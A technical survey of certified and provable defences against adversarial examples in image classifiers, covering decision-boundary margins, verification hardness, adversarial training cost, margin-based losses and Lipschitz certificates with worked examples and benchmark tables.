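# Certified and provable defences that train inputs away from decision boundaries, and what they cost in training compute

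## Distance to the decision boundary, attacks and proofs

Certified defences train a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, so that someone can then prove that small changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. They protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice. An input is vulnerable when it lies close to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the answer switches from one class to another. Many defences therefore try to move the boundary away from the training inputs.

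The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, with size measured by a chosen norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The inputs within ε of an original x form a ball around it (in l∞ the "ball" is a box). With pixel values between 0 and 1, typical l∞ radii are 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

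### Two kinds of margin

A classification network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The input margin is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the decision changes. Only the input margin determines how far an attacker must move the input to change the decision. Multiplying every weight and bias in the last layer by ten also multiplies every logit margin by ten, but it doesn't move the boundary.

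Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write the input margin as an optimisation problem. If the network assigns class c to the input x, the task is to find the smallest change δ that lets some other class catch up:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{s\neq c} f_s(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_c(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta\in C$$

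Here $f_s$ is the logit of class s, and C is the set of valid inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

For a linear classifier without the constraint C, the distance to the decision boundary can be calculated by hand. For one rival class, let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and m the difference between their logits at x. A change δ reaches the boundary between the two classes when it reduces the logit difference to zero, so ⟨w, δ⟩ = −m. By Hölder's inequality, |⟨w, δ⟩| is at most $\|w\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, where $l_q$ is the dual norm of $l_p$, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So δ must have length at least $m/\|w\|_q$, and some δ of exactly this length always reaches the boundary. The l2 norm is its own dual, and l1 and l∞ are dual to each other.

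Suppose the weight difference is (3, 4) and the logit margin is 2:

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance to the boundary | A smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| l∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | (−2/7, −2/7) |
| l1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

With several rival classes, the input margin is the smallest of these distances, and the class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest. If a class trails by 3 and the weight difference is (6, 8), its boundary is 0.3 away in l2, closer than that of the class in the example above. The distance also depends on dimension. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, a weight difference of 0.1 at every pixel has a dual norm of 78.4 for an l∞ attacker, who can erase a logit margin of 2 by shifting each pixel by about 0.026.

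### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

Most of this literature concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), hidden units that output max(0, t) for input t. A unit is on when t is positive and off otherwise. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is a single affine function on the inputs with that pattern (a linear region), and the search is easy. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed in *Reluplex* that solvers that enumerate the cases run into this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory.

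Katz and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the enumeration. They showed that such a method would also solve 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three alternatives each. Their construction turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input x, 1 for true and 0 for false, and its negation is 1 − x. A clause with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 otherwise. The ReLU makes two or three true alternatives count the same as one. The output adds up the clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when the output can reach the number of clauses. Deciding what a ReLU network can output is therefore NP-hard, so an algorithm that did it in polynomial time for every network would prove P = NP.

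The original proof had a gap because network inputs are real numbers, and the extra units meant to force them close to 0 or 1 also allowed values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, fixed this with a pair of ReLUs that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also showed that the hardness remains with a single hidden layer and a single output, but disappears if the number of ReLUs is bounded. For robustness, the relevant input set is a small ball. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) covers this case by showing that, with one hidden layer and one output, verification stays hard over any input set that contains an open set.

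Even approximating the distance is hard in the general case. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, for the l1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true distance unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons. For ten thousand neurons, that factor is about nine. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports a result by Soltanalian that exact verification remains intractable when random noise is added to every parameter, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, so the hardness does not depend on precisely chosen weights.

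These theorems show only that no method is fast on every network. A particular network can be much easier, and how much easier depends a good deal on its training.

### Adversarial training and the passes it needs

The usual defence skips the proof. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed robust training as a min-max problem:

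$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The weights are θ, the true label is y, and L is a loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, the outer minimum the trainer's. Since nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at each training step, Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l∞ radius, one training step on a batch of images goes like this:

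1. Start from a random point in the ball around each image.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Clip the result so that it stays within ε of the original image and within the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken h steps.
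6. Run one more forward and backward pass on the final images, this time to get the gradient for the weights, and update the weights.

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, while adversarial training with an h-step attack needs h + 1 of each. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, so they needed 41 and 8 pairs of passes per batch. Training time grows roughly in line with the number of passes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 5,418 minutes for 7-step training on CIFAR-10 and 780 for ordinary training, a ratio of 6.9. This is a little under the 8 expected from counting passes and close to the simpler rule in *Fast is better than free* (2020), which puts the slowdown at h, here 7. This multiple is the baseline for comparing the training compute of any other defence.

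Step 6 updates the weights using the gradient at the attacked image. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, says this is the right gradient if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found a true maximum. With ReLU networks the loss is not continuously differentiable, and PGD is not guaranteed to find a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues admit both gaps and rely on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

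### What an attack establishes and what a proof establishes

Three error rates recur below. Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network misclassifies. Robust error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies under some change within ε, including no change. Certified error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or that lack a certificate, which is a proof that no change within ε alters the decision.

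Robust error is the quantity of interest, but it is usually unknown. A successful attack shows that an input is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't show that the input is safe, because a better attack might succeed. The error under attack is therefore a lower bound on robust error. Certified error is an upper bound, because certified inputs are provably safe but inputs without a certificate may be safe too.

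Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the exact robust error of one small, adversarially trained MNIST network at an l∞ radius of 0.1. Clean error was 4.02%, and PGD raised it to 9.03%. The exact robust error was 9.74%, while the best earlier proof technique had given an upper bound of 15.41%. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, PGD thus missed 71 vulnerable ones, and the earlier technique failed to certify 567 that were safe.

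The gap of 71 images widens with the radius and depends on the strength of the attack. At radius 0.3, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack from one starting point and 89.3% against a 100-step attack from 20 starting points. Attacks can also overstate an input's distance to the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues computed this distance exactly, in the l2 norm, for nearly every test image of a traffic-sign classifier. For 18.5% of the test set, the Carlini-Wagner attack, then considered among the best, had found a perturbation at least 10% longer than necessary.

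Verifiers are programs that search for certificates, and they can be complete or incomplete. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a certificate or an adversarial example for every input. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return no answer for a robust input.

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier is complete and uses mixed integer programming (MIP), which means solving linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input t, and t is known to stay between l and u over the whole ball. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off; either way it is stable and one linear equation describes it. Otherwise it is unstable, and the program describes its output r with a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

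$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge t,\qquad r\le u\,a,\qquad r\le t-l(1-a)$$

Setting a = 1 forces r = t, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0. Another constraint requires a rival class to score higher than the true one. Any solution to the whole system is an adversarial example, so a proof that no solution exists is a certificate.

A solver first lets the on/off switches take fractional values and solves the resulting linear program, which is easier. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only where that program doesn't settle the question. This procedure is called branch and bound. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, splits units in a similar way. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how each split produces two new problems, one for each state of the unit. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives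 delaying these splits as the key idea of Reluplex.

An incomplete verifier can stop after solving the fractional version. For a unit with l = −1 and u = 3, an input of t = 0 should give an output of 0, but a fractional switch allows any output up to 0.75. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier allows for outputs that no real input can produce. On small MNIST networks that had not been trained for the verifier being used, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified l∞ distance was less than half the true one.

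The number of unstable units largely determines how long a complete verifier runs. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture, each with 4,804 ReLUs. The network trained on a provable bound had about 121 unstable units per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. The adversarially trained network had about 546 and took 136 seconds. The solver also reached its 20-minute limit on some of that network's images, so its robust error could only be placed between 4.21% and 7.21%. Faster verifiers have followed, many of which use incomplete bounds inside branch and bound, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes hard cases as often infeasible to verify within a reasonable compute budget.

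### Adding a penalty or replacing the loss

A trainer who wants provable margins can change the training loss in two ways. One is to keep the ordinary loss on the clean image and add a penalty, which grows as the image's estimated distance to the boundary shrinks:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,R(\theta,x,y)$$

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the trainer will give up for distance, and λ = 0 is ordinary training.

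The other way is to replace the clean loss with an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For each rival class, an incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the true class's lead over that class anywhere in the ball, and the trainer applies the loss to these bounds. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the point the attack found, which is at most the worst-case loss.

Suppose there are two classes and the true class leads by 2 on the clean image. PGD finds a point where the lead is 0.3, and a verifier can prove only that the lead never falls below −0.5. Cross-entropy is then 0.13 on the clean image, 0.55 at the attacked point and 0.97 on the verifier's bound, so the true worst case lies between 0.55 and 0.97. If training lifts the verifier's bound above zero, the image is already certified at the radius used in training. Training with a penalty yields a certificate only if the distance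 in the penalty is a true lower bound on the input margin, or if a separate verifier supplies the proof after training. Otherwise, the penalty can be small while the network remains easy to attack.

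## Enlarging the margin without a proof

For a linear classifier, the input margin is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of the weight difference. In a deep network, which has no fixed weight difference, the difference between the logits' gradients at a given image plays the same role for very small changes to that image. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses this substitution to define a training loss.

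### Estimating the distance from the slope

Let $\varphi_i(x)=f_y(x)-f_i(x)$ be the lead of the true class y over a rival class i. For a small change δ, the lead is approximately $\varphi_i(x)+\langle\nabla_x\varphi_i(x),\delta\rangle$. Setting this to zero gives the linear problem again, so the estimated distance is

$$\tilde d_i(x)=\frac{\varphi_i(x)}{\|\nabla_x\varphi_i(x)\|_q}$$

The estimate is negative when the rival outscores the true class. Elsayed and colleagues choose a target distance τ and penalise every shortfall:

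$$\max\{0,\ \tau-\tilde d_i(x)\}$$

The loss is then the sum or the maximum of these penalties over the rival classes. With τ = 0.3, a correctly classified image at an estimated distance of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.2. A misclassified image at the same distance incurs 0.4, because it has to cross the boundary first. The same formula works for hidden layers, with the layer's output in place of x.

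The estimate can be badly wrong when the lead is curved. Take an input with a single coordinate t, an image at t = 0 and the lead

$$\varphi(t)=2-a\,t-(2-a)\,t^2,\qquad 0<a<2.$$

For every a, the lead reaches zero at t = 1 and, on the negative side, only further away, so the input margin is always 1. But the slope at the image has size a, so the estimate is 2/a, which is 2 when a = 1 and 20 when a = 0.1. Training that lowered a from 1 to 0.1 would multiply the estimated margin by ten without moving the boundary.

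The estimate overstates the distance here because the lead falls faster away from the image than at it. If the lead is a convex function of the input, the estimate never overstates the distance. In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact if the whole ball around the image, out to the predicted boundary, lies in one linear region, which is why Croce and colleagues also penalise small distances to the region's edge.

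Elsayed and colleagues also simplified the training step. The loss contains a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to the weights requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. To avoid this, they treat the denominator, the slope at the image, as a constant during backpropagation and recompute it on each forward pass. On MNIST this made little difference to accuracy. However, it removes the direct incentive to reduce the slope and adds an incentive to inflate the logits. Scaling up the last layer increases the lead and the slope by the same factor, so the estimate doesn't change, but when the slope is held constant during the update, a larger lead counts as a larger margin.

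The robustness tests used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and an iterated version of it. On ImageNet, accuracy against FGSM at an l∞ radius of 0.1 was 44%, compared with 33% after ordinary training. On MNIST at the same radius, accuracy rose from 67% to 90% against adversarial examples made on a separate, ordinarily trained network. Neither result is strong evidence of robustness to a determined attacker, because the ImageNet attack takes only one step and the MNIST attack never uses the defended network's gradients.

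### Searching for the boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replaced the estimate with a search. MMA stands for max-margin adversarial. The method minimises

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{\text{misclassified}}L(\theta,x,y)$$

where $d_\theta(x)$ is the input margin and $d_{\max}$ is a distance beyond which an image needs no more attention. For each correctly classified image, the search goes as follows:

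1. Run a PGD attack, with the distance found for this image in the previous epoch as its radius.
2. Draw a line from the image through the attacked point. If the attack succeeded, the line crosses the boundary between the two. If it failed, look for a crossing further out.
3. Find the crossing by ten steps of bisection.
4. Store its distance as the image's new radius. If the distance is below $d_{\max}$, train on the crossing point.

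Each image thus gets its own radius, which can grow as training proceeds. Like any attack, the search can still overstate the margin.

To increase the margin, the trainer needs its gradient with respect to the weights, although the margin is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. Let φ now be the lead over the strongest rival and x̂ the nearest boundary point. Then

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta(x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\varphi(\hat x,\theta)}{\|\nabla_x\varphi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}$$

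The numerator is how much a small change in the weights changes the lead at x̂. The boundary then shifts until the lead is zero again, and the denominator is how fast the lead changes per unit of distance. Ding and colleagues derived a version for smooth norms. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, proved this form for every $l_p$ norm, including l∞. The result requires φ to be differentiable at x̂ and x̂ to move smoothly as the weights change. It also holds at a boundary point that is only locally the nearest.

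In the curved example, the derivative of the lead with respect to a is −t + t², which is zero at the boundary point t = 1. The formula therefore correctly gives no gain from changing a, while the first-order estimate 2/a increases as a decreases.

MMA minimises cross-entropy at the crossing point, which pushes the weights in the right direction for each image. But it leaves out the formula's division by the slope, so the images in a batch do not contribute in the right proportions.

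Ding and colleagues also showed that the effect of adversarial training with a fixed radius ε on an image's margin depends on which of the two is larger. If ε is smaller than the margin, the worst point within that radius is still on the right side of the boundary, and reducing the loss there raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, the worst point is already on the wrong side. Training then raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may grow or shrink. In an l2 experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of 500 tracked training images had margins below 0.05 at the end of adversarial training, compared with 20.4% for MMA. Adversarial training with an l∞ radius of 24/255 reached a clean accuracy of only 10.9%, close to guessing among ten classes. Growing the radius gradually from zero brought clean accuracy to 58.4%.

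On CIFAR-10, MMA with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 had 47.2% accuracy at radius 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255, compared with 46.5% and 12.3% for adversarial training at 8/255. These figures count an image as robust only if every attack in a large set failed, including transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial examples made on other networks. An earlier variant of MMA, trained without an extra loss on clean images, scored 53.7% under direct attack but 46.3% once Ding and colleagues added transfer attacks. They traced the gap to a loss surface so flat that PGD made little progress on it, both in testing and in the search during training. Adding the clean loss gave the surface more slope and cut the gap from 7.4 points to 3.0.

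### Putting the vulnerable images first

Xu and colleagues measured how often adversarial training moves the decision boundary closer to an image. They defined the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin changes during training, and computed it from the margin gradient. They then gave two partly trained networks one step each of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Among images with margins below 8/255, the margin shrank for 28.8% on one network and 29.4% on the other, even though the update used those images. This fits the analysis by Ding and colleagues, because ε exceeds the margin for these images.

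Their remedy is Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). It adds to the ordinary loss a cost that falls as the margin R grows:

$$h(R)=\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha R}\ \text{ if } R<r_0,\qquad h(R)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

This cost function is steepest at R = 0, so small margins get the most weight. With the CIFAR-10 settings (α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255), an image on the boundary gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one at the cut-off, before the division by the slope in the margin gradient. Most of the selection comes from the cut-off, which drops images that are far from the boundary.

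DyART finds boundary points with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB). FAB in effect repeats the first-order estimate. It linearises the boundary, steps onto the linear version with a pull back towards the original image, and linearises again. Doing this for every rival class takes a lot of compute, so Xu and colleagues replace the highest rival score with a smooth upper bound computed from all the rival scores. The resulting soft boundary is at least as close to the image as the real one, and each search step needs only one linearisation. The soft margin is in principle a lower bound on the true margin, but 20 steps of FAB don't reliably find the nearest point, even locally. Xu and colleagues discard points that fail two checks and skip a third check that almost no points would pass, so the distances they compute are not certified bounds.

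They compared the methods on a large CIFAR-10 network using AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
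| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

MMA falls nine points behind adversarial training at 8/255 and loses its advantage at 16/255. The networks differ from those of Ding and colleagues, so the attack may not explain the whole reversal. DyART beats adversarial training at every radius, by 1.5 points at 8/255, but it leads TRADES there by only 0.4. One step of DyART also moved the boundary the wrong way less often. On the ordinarily trained network, it reduced the margin for 15.3% of the images within 4/255 of the boundary, compared with 29.2% for adversarial training.

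### Does the simple loss suffice?

DyART differs from the large-margin loss in several ways at once. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to find out which of them matter. They trained VGG-16, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255. Starting from the large-margin loss, they added DyART's components in steps:

- a burn-in, meaning a period of ordinary training before the margin penalty starts
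- the exponential cost in place of the hinge, with a weight λ of 25 or 1,000
- FAB in place of the first-order estimate
- the soft boundary

They simplified both parent methods by applying the large-margin loss only to the input layer and the strongest rival class, and by running DyART without weight averaging. They tuned learning rates and batch sizes, and used accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on held-out images to decide when to stop training. Each row below shows the network with the best accuracy against Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, an improved PGD attack and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

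| Training | Clean (%) | Auto-PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| with burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| with FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| with FAB and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
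| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The best simple variant beats DyART by almost 16 points under Auto-PGD, but under AutoAttack it loses all its robustness, while DyART loses 0.3 points. Nearly half the test images had counted as robust only because Auto-PGD missed adversarial examples that existed. A likely cause, which Brooks and colleagues did not test, is that the constant denominator encourages inflated logits. When the logits are very large, cross-entropy is almost flat around a correctly classified image, so an attack on cross-entropy has no direction to follow. FAB, which is also part of AutoAttack, uses ratios of leads to slopes, so inflated logits don't impede it.

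They conclude that burn-in and the exponential cost help, that a more accurate distance need not, and that an accurate margin gradient helps greatly. The first two claims rest on the Auto-PGD column, but those gains almost entirely disappear in the AutoAttack column. The exponential cost brought no gain at λ = 25. The jump came at λ = 1,000, but they tried the original hinge only up to λ = 25. Selecting networks by their accuracy under PGD probably made matters worse, since it favours networks on which PGD fails.

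The claim about the margin gradient is more plausible, because DyART is the only method in the table that uses it and the only one that remained robust. But no experiment isolated the gradient's effect. DyART also uses the exponential cost, FAB, the soft boundary and a burn-in, and the table has no variant with all of these and the old gradient. The comparison does show that the simple loss, as Brooks and colleagues trained it, gave no robustness at this radius.

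### Straightening the loss

Another line of work targets the curvature that misleads both the first-order estimate and gradient attacks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss ℓ departs from its linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\langle\delta,\nabla_x\ell(x)\rangle\big|$$

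When γ is small, an attack with few steps gives a close estimate of the worst-case loss. If the loss were exactly linear, a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient would reach the worst point of an l∞ ball, where the loss is $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1$. With some curvature, the loss after that step is at most γ below this value and the true maximum is at most γ above it, so one step comes within 2γ of the maximum.

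Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps and tracked γ. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. With one or two, it was around 10, so a single-step attack could miss the worst case by up to about 20 in cross-entropy, which would make it useless as a test. Training against so few steps had curved the loss surface until the attack stopped working, a failure known as gradient obfuscation.

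Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises γ directly:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\langle\delta^*,\nabla_x\ell(x)\rangle\big|$$

Here δ* is the change at which the linear approximation is least accurate, and the last term discourages a steep slope in that direction. In the curved example, the same measure applied to the lead over a radius of 1 equals 2 − a. It rises from 1 to 1.9 as a falls from 1 to 0.1, so this penalty would discourage the decrease in a that inflates the first-order estimate.

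LLR aims to keep the slope of the loss constant across the ball, which does not require the loss to be flat. The surface that hindered PGD in MMA training, by contrast, had too little slope. If γ were known exactly, it would give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. But training searches for δ* with a few gradient steps and may miss the largest departure from linearity, so LLR yields no certificate.

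Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) had proposed a related penalty in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They found that adversarial training sharply reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They then penalised curvature directly, in a method known as CURE, and reported robustness on a par with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods on one architecture with a smooth activation function and attacked them at 8/255 with increasing strength. The strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt does. Accuracies are in per cent:

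| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27 | 57.94 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 49.41 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 53.03 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 56.44 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

Adversarial training was the most accurate method under the weak attack but fell to third under the very strong one, losing 8.2 points while LLR lost 3.6. CURE was less accurate than adversarial training at every attack strength, so this test did not support the claimed parity. LLR was the most accurate under the very strong attack, but TRADES, which has no explicit curvature penalty, lost even less accuracy between the weak and very strong attacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47% accuracy under a strong attack.

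Later work controlled curvature through the network's own activation functions. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that those with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images declines as adversarial training continues.

A guaranteed limit on curvature can also support a proof. Suppose the gradient of the lead changes by at most M per unit of l2 distance. A change of length r can then lower the lead by at most $\|\nabla_x\varphi(x)\|_2\,r+\tfrac{M}{2}r^2$, and the decision is safe against that rival for every r at which this bound stays below φ(x). In the curved example with a = 1, the slope has size 1 and M = 2, so the condition is r + r² < 2. This gives the true margin of 1, where the first-order estimate gave 2. A ReLU network has no finite M, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit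 switches, so the method needs smooth activations.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes an upper bound on the network's curvature from its layers and penalises that bound during training. An alternative version of its loss rewards large certified radii on correctly classified images. It uses a decreasing convex function much like the one in DyART, but applies it to a proven distance. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the network's curvature bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds.

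## Proving the margin with a Lipschitz bound

A proof from curvature needs a smooth network. A bound on the slope itself also works for ReLU networks, and the proof is shorter. Let φ again be the true class's lead over one rival, and suppose φ has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between two inputs in the attacker's norm. Then for any change δ

$$\varphi(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \varphi(x)-L\,\|\delta\|_p$$

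The right-hand side is positive when $\|\delta\|_p<\varphi(x)/L$, so no perturbation smaller than this ratio can switch the prediction to the rival class. With several rival classes, the certified distance is the smallest of their ratios.

Suppose the score for an image's predicted class exceeds the score for class A by 1.2 and class B by 1.5, and these differences have Lipschitz constants of 4 and 6. Dividing each difference by its constant gives 0.3 and 0.25, so no change to the image shorter than 0.25 can alter the decision.

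For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weight difference, and the certificate equals the input margin. For a deep network, the hard part is finding an L that is both valid and small.

### From the slope at the image to the slope around it

The large-margin loss divides the lead by the slope at the image itself, which proves nothing because the lead may fall faster elsewhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced that slope with the largest one in a ball of radius R around the image. If the network predicts class c, its decision cannot change within the distance

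$$\alpha=\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|z-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(z)-\nabla f_j(z)\|_q},\ R\right\}$$

The proof writes the change in the lead as an integral of the slope along the line from x to x + δ, then bounds every slope on that line by the largest slope in the ball. This bound holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius cannot exceed R. A larger R raises that cap, but it may also raise the slope bound by including points where the slope is steeper.

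The curved example from the previous section, $\varphi(t)=2-at-(2-a)t^2$, shows how the versions differ. Its input margin is 1 for every a. With a = 1, the slope within distance R of the image reaches 1 + 2R, so the certificate is the R that solves 2/(1 + 2R) = R, which is about 0.78. When a falls to 0.1, the first-order estimate rises from 2 to 20, while the certificate falls slightly to 0.71. A single bound for all inputs is looser. If the valid inputs run from −1 to 1, the largest slope for a = 1 is 3, and the certificate is 2/3.

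Hein and Andriushchenko calculated the local bound for kernel classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. They used a smooth version of the ReLU whose derivative rises with its input. Within an l2 ball of radius R, a hidden unit's input can move by at most R times the length of its weight vector, which gives a smallest and a largest derivative for each unit. Combining these limits bounds the slope of the lead. The technique works in principle for deeper networks, but it requires following almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

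For training they proposed the cross-Lipschitz regulariser, a penalty on the squared slope differences between all pairs of the K classes, averaged over the n training inputs x:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big\|\nabla\big(f_j-f_k\big)(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The penalty measures the slope only at each training input, so it is a proxy for the quantity in the guarantee, and the proof comes from a separate calculation after training. Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change any logit's lead over another, and it doesn't change the penalty either.

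On MNIST, kernel classifiers trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty had a lower test error than those trained with the standard regulariser, and attacks on them needed larger changes. Hein and Andriushchenko also compared the local guarantee with one from a global Lipschitz bound, using networks with 1,024 hidden units. On MNIST, the global guarantee averaged 0.69 times the local one without regularisation and 0.21 times with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the ratios were 0.22 and 0.17. The MNIST drop makes sense if the penalty flattens the network near the images but leaves it steep in between, where the predicted class has to change. A global bound has to cover those steep regions, so it benefits little from the flat ones.

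Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global Lipschitz bounds would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. They were right about ordinarily trained networks, but later work made global bounds useful by changing the network to suit them.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

A global bound takes little compute to calculate because the layers' Lipschitz constants can be multiplied. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $L_1L_2$. For a linear layer and the l2 norm, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A ReLU has constant 1. The product over all layers is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and it holds for every input.

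*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) turned this product into a certificate and a training loss. L is now a Lipschitz bound for the whole vector of logits. If that vector moves by a distance s, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·s, so the certified l2 radius is the logit margin divided by √2·L. A tighter version replaces √2·L with a Lipschitz bound for the layers before the last one, multiplied by the l2 norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

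Training includes the same inequality in the loss. For a chosen radius c, the trainer adds √2·c·L to every logit except the true class's before computing the usual cross-entropy. Suppose the true class leads a single rival by 2, L is 3 and c is 0.5. Adding 2.12 to the rival's logit puts it ahead by 0.12 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.76. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the lead or, because the computation of L is differentiable, by lowering L. Scaling up the last layer's weights multiplies the lead and the added term by the same factor, so it cannot certify an image that wasn't already certified. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier because it ignores its input.

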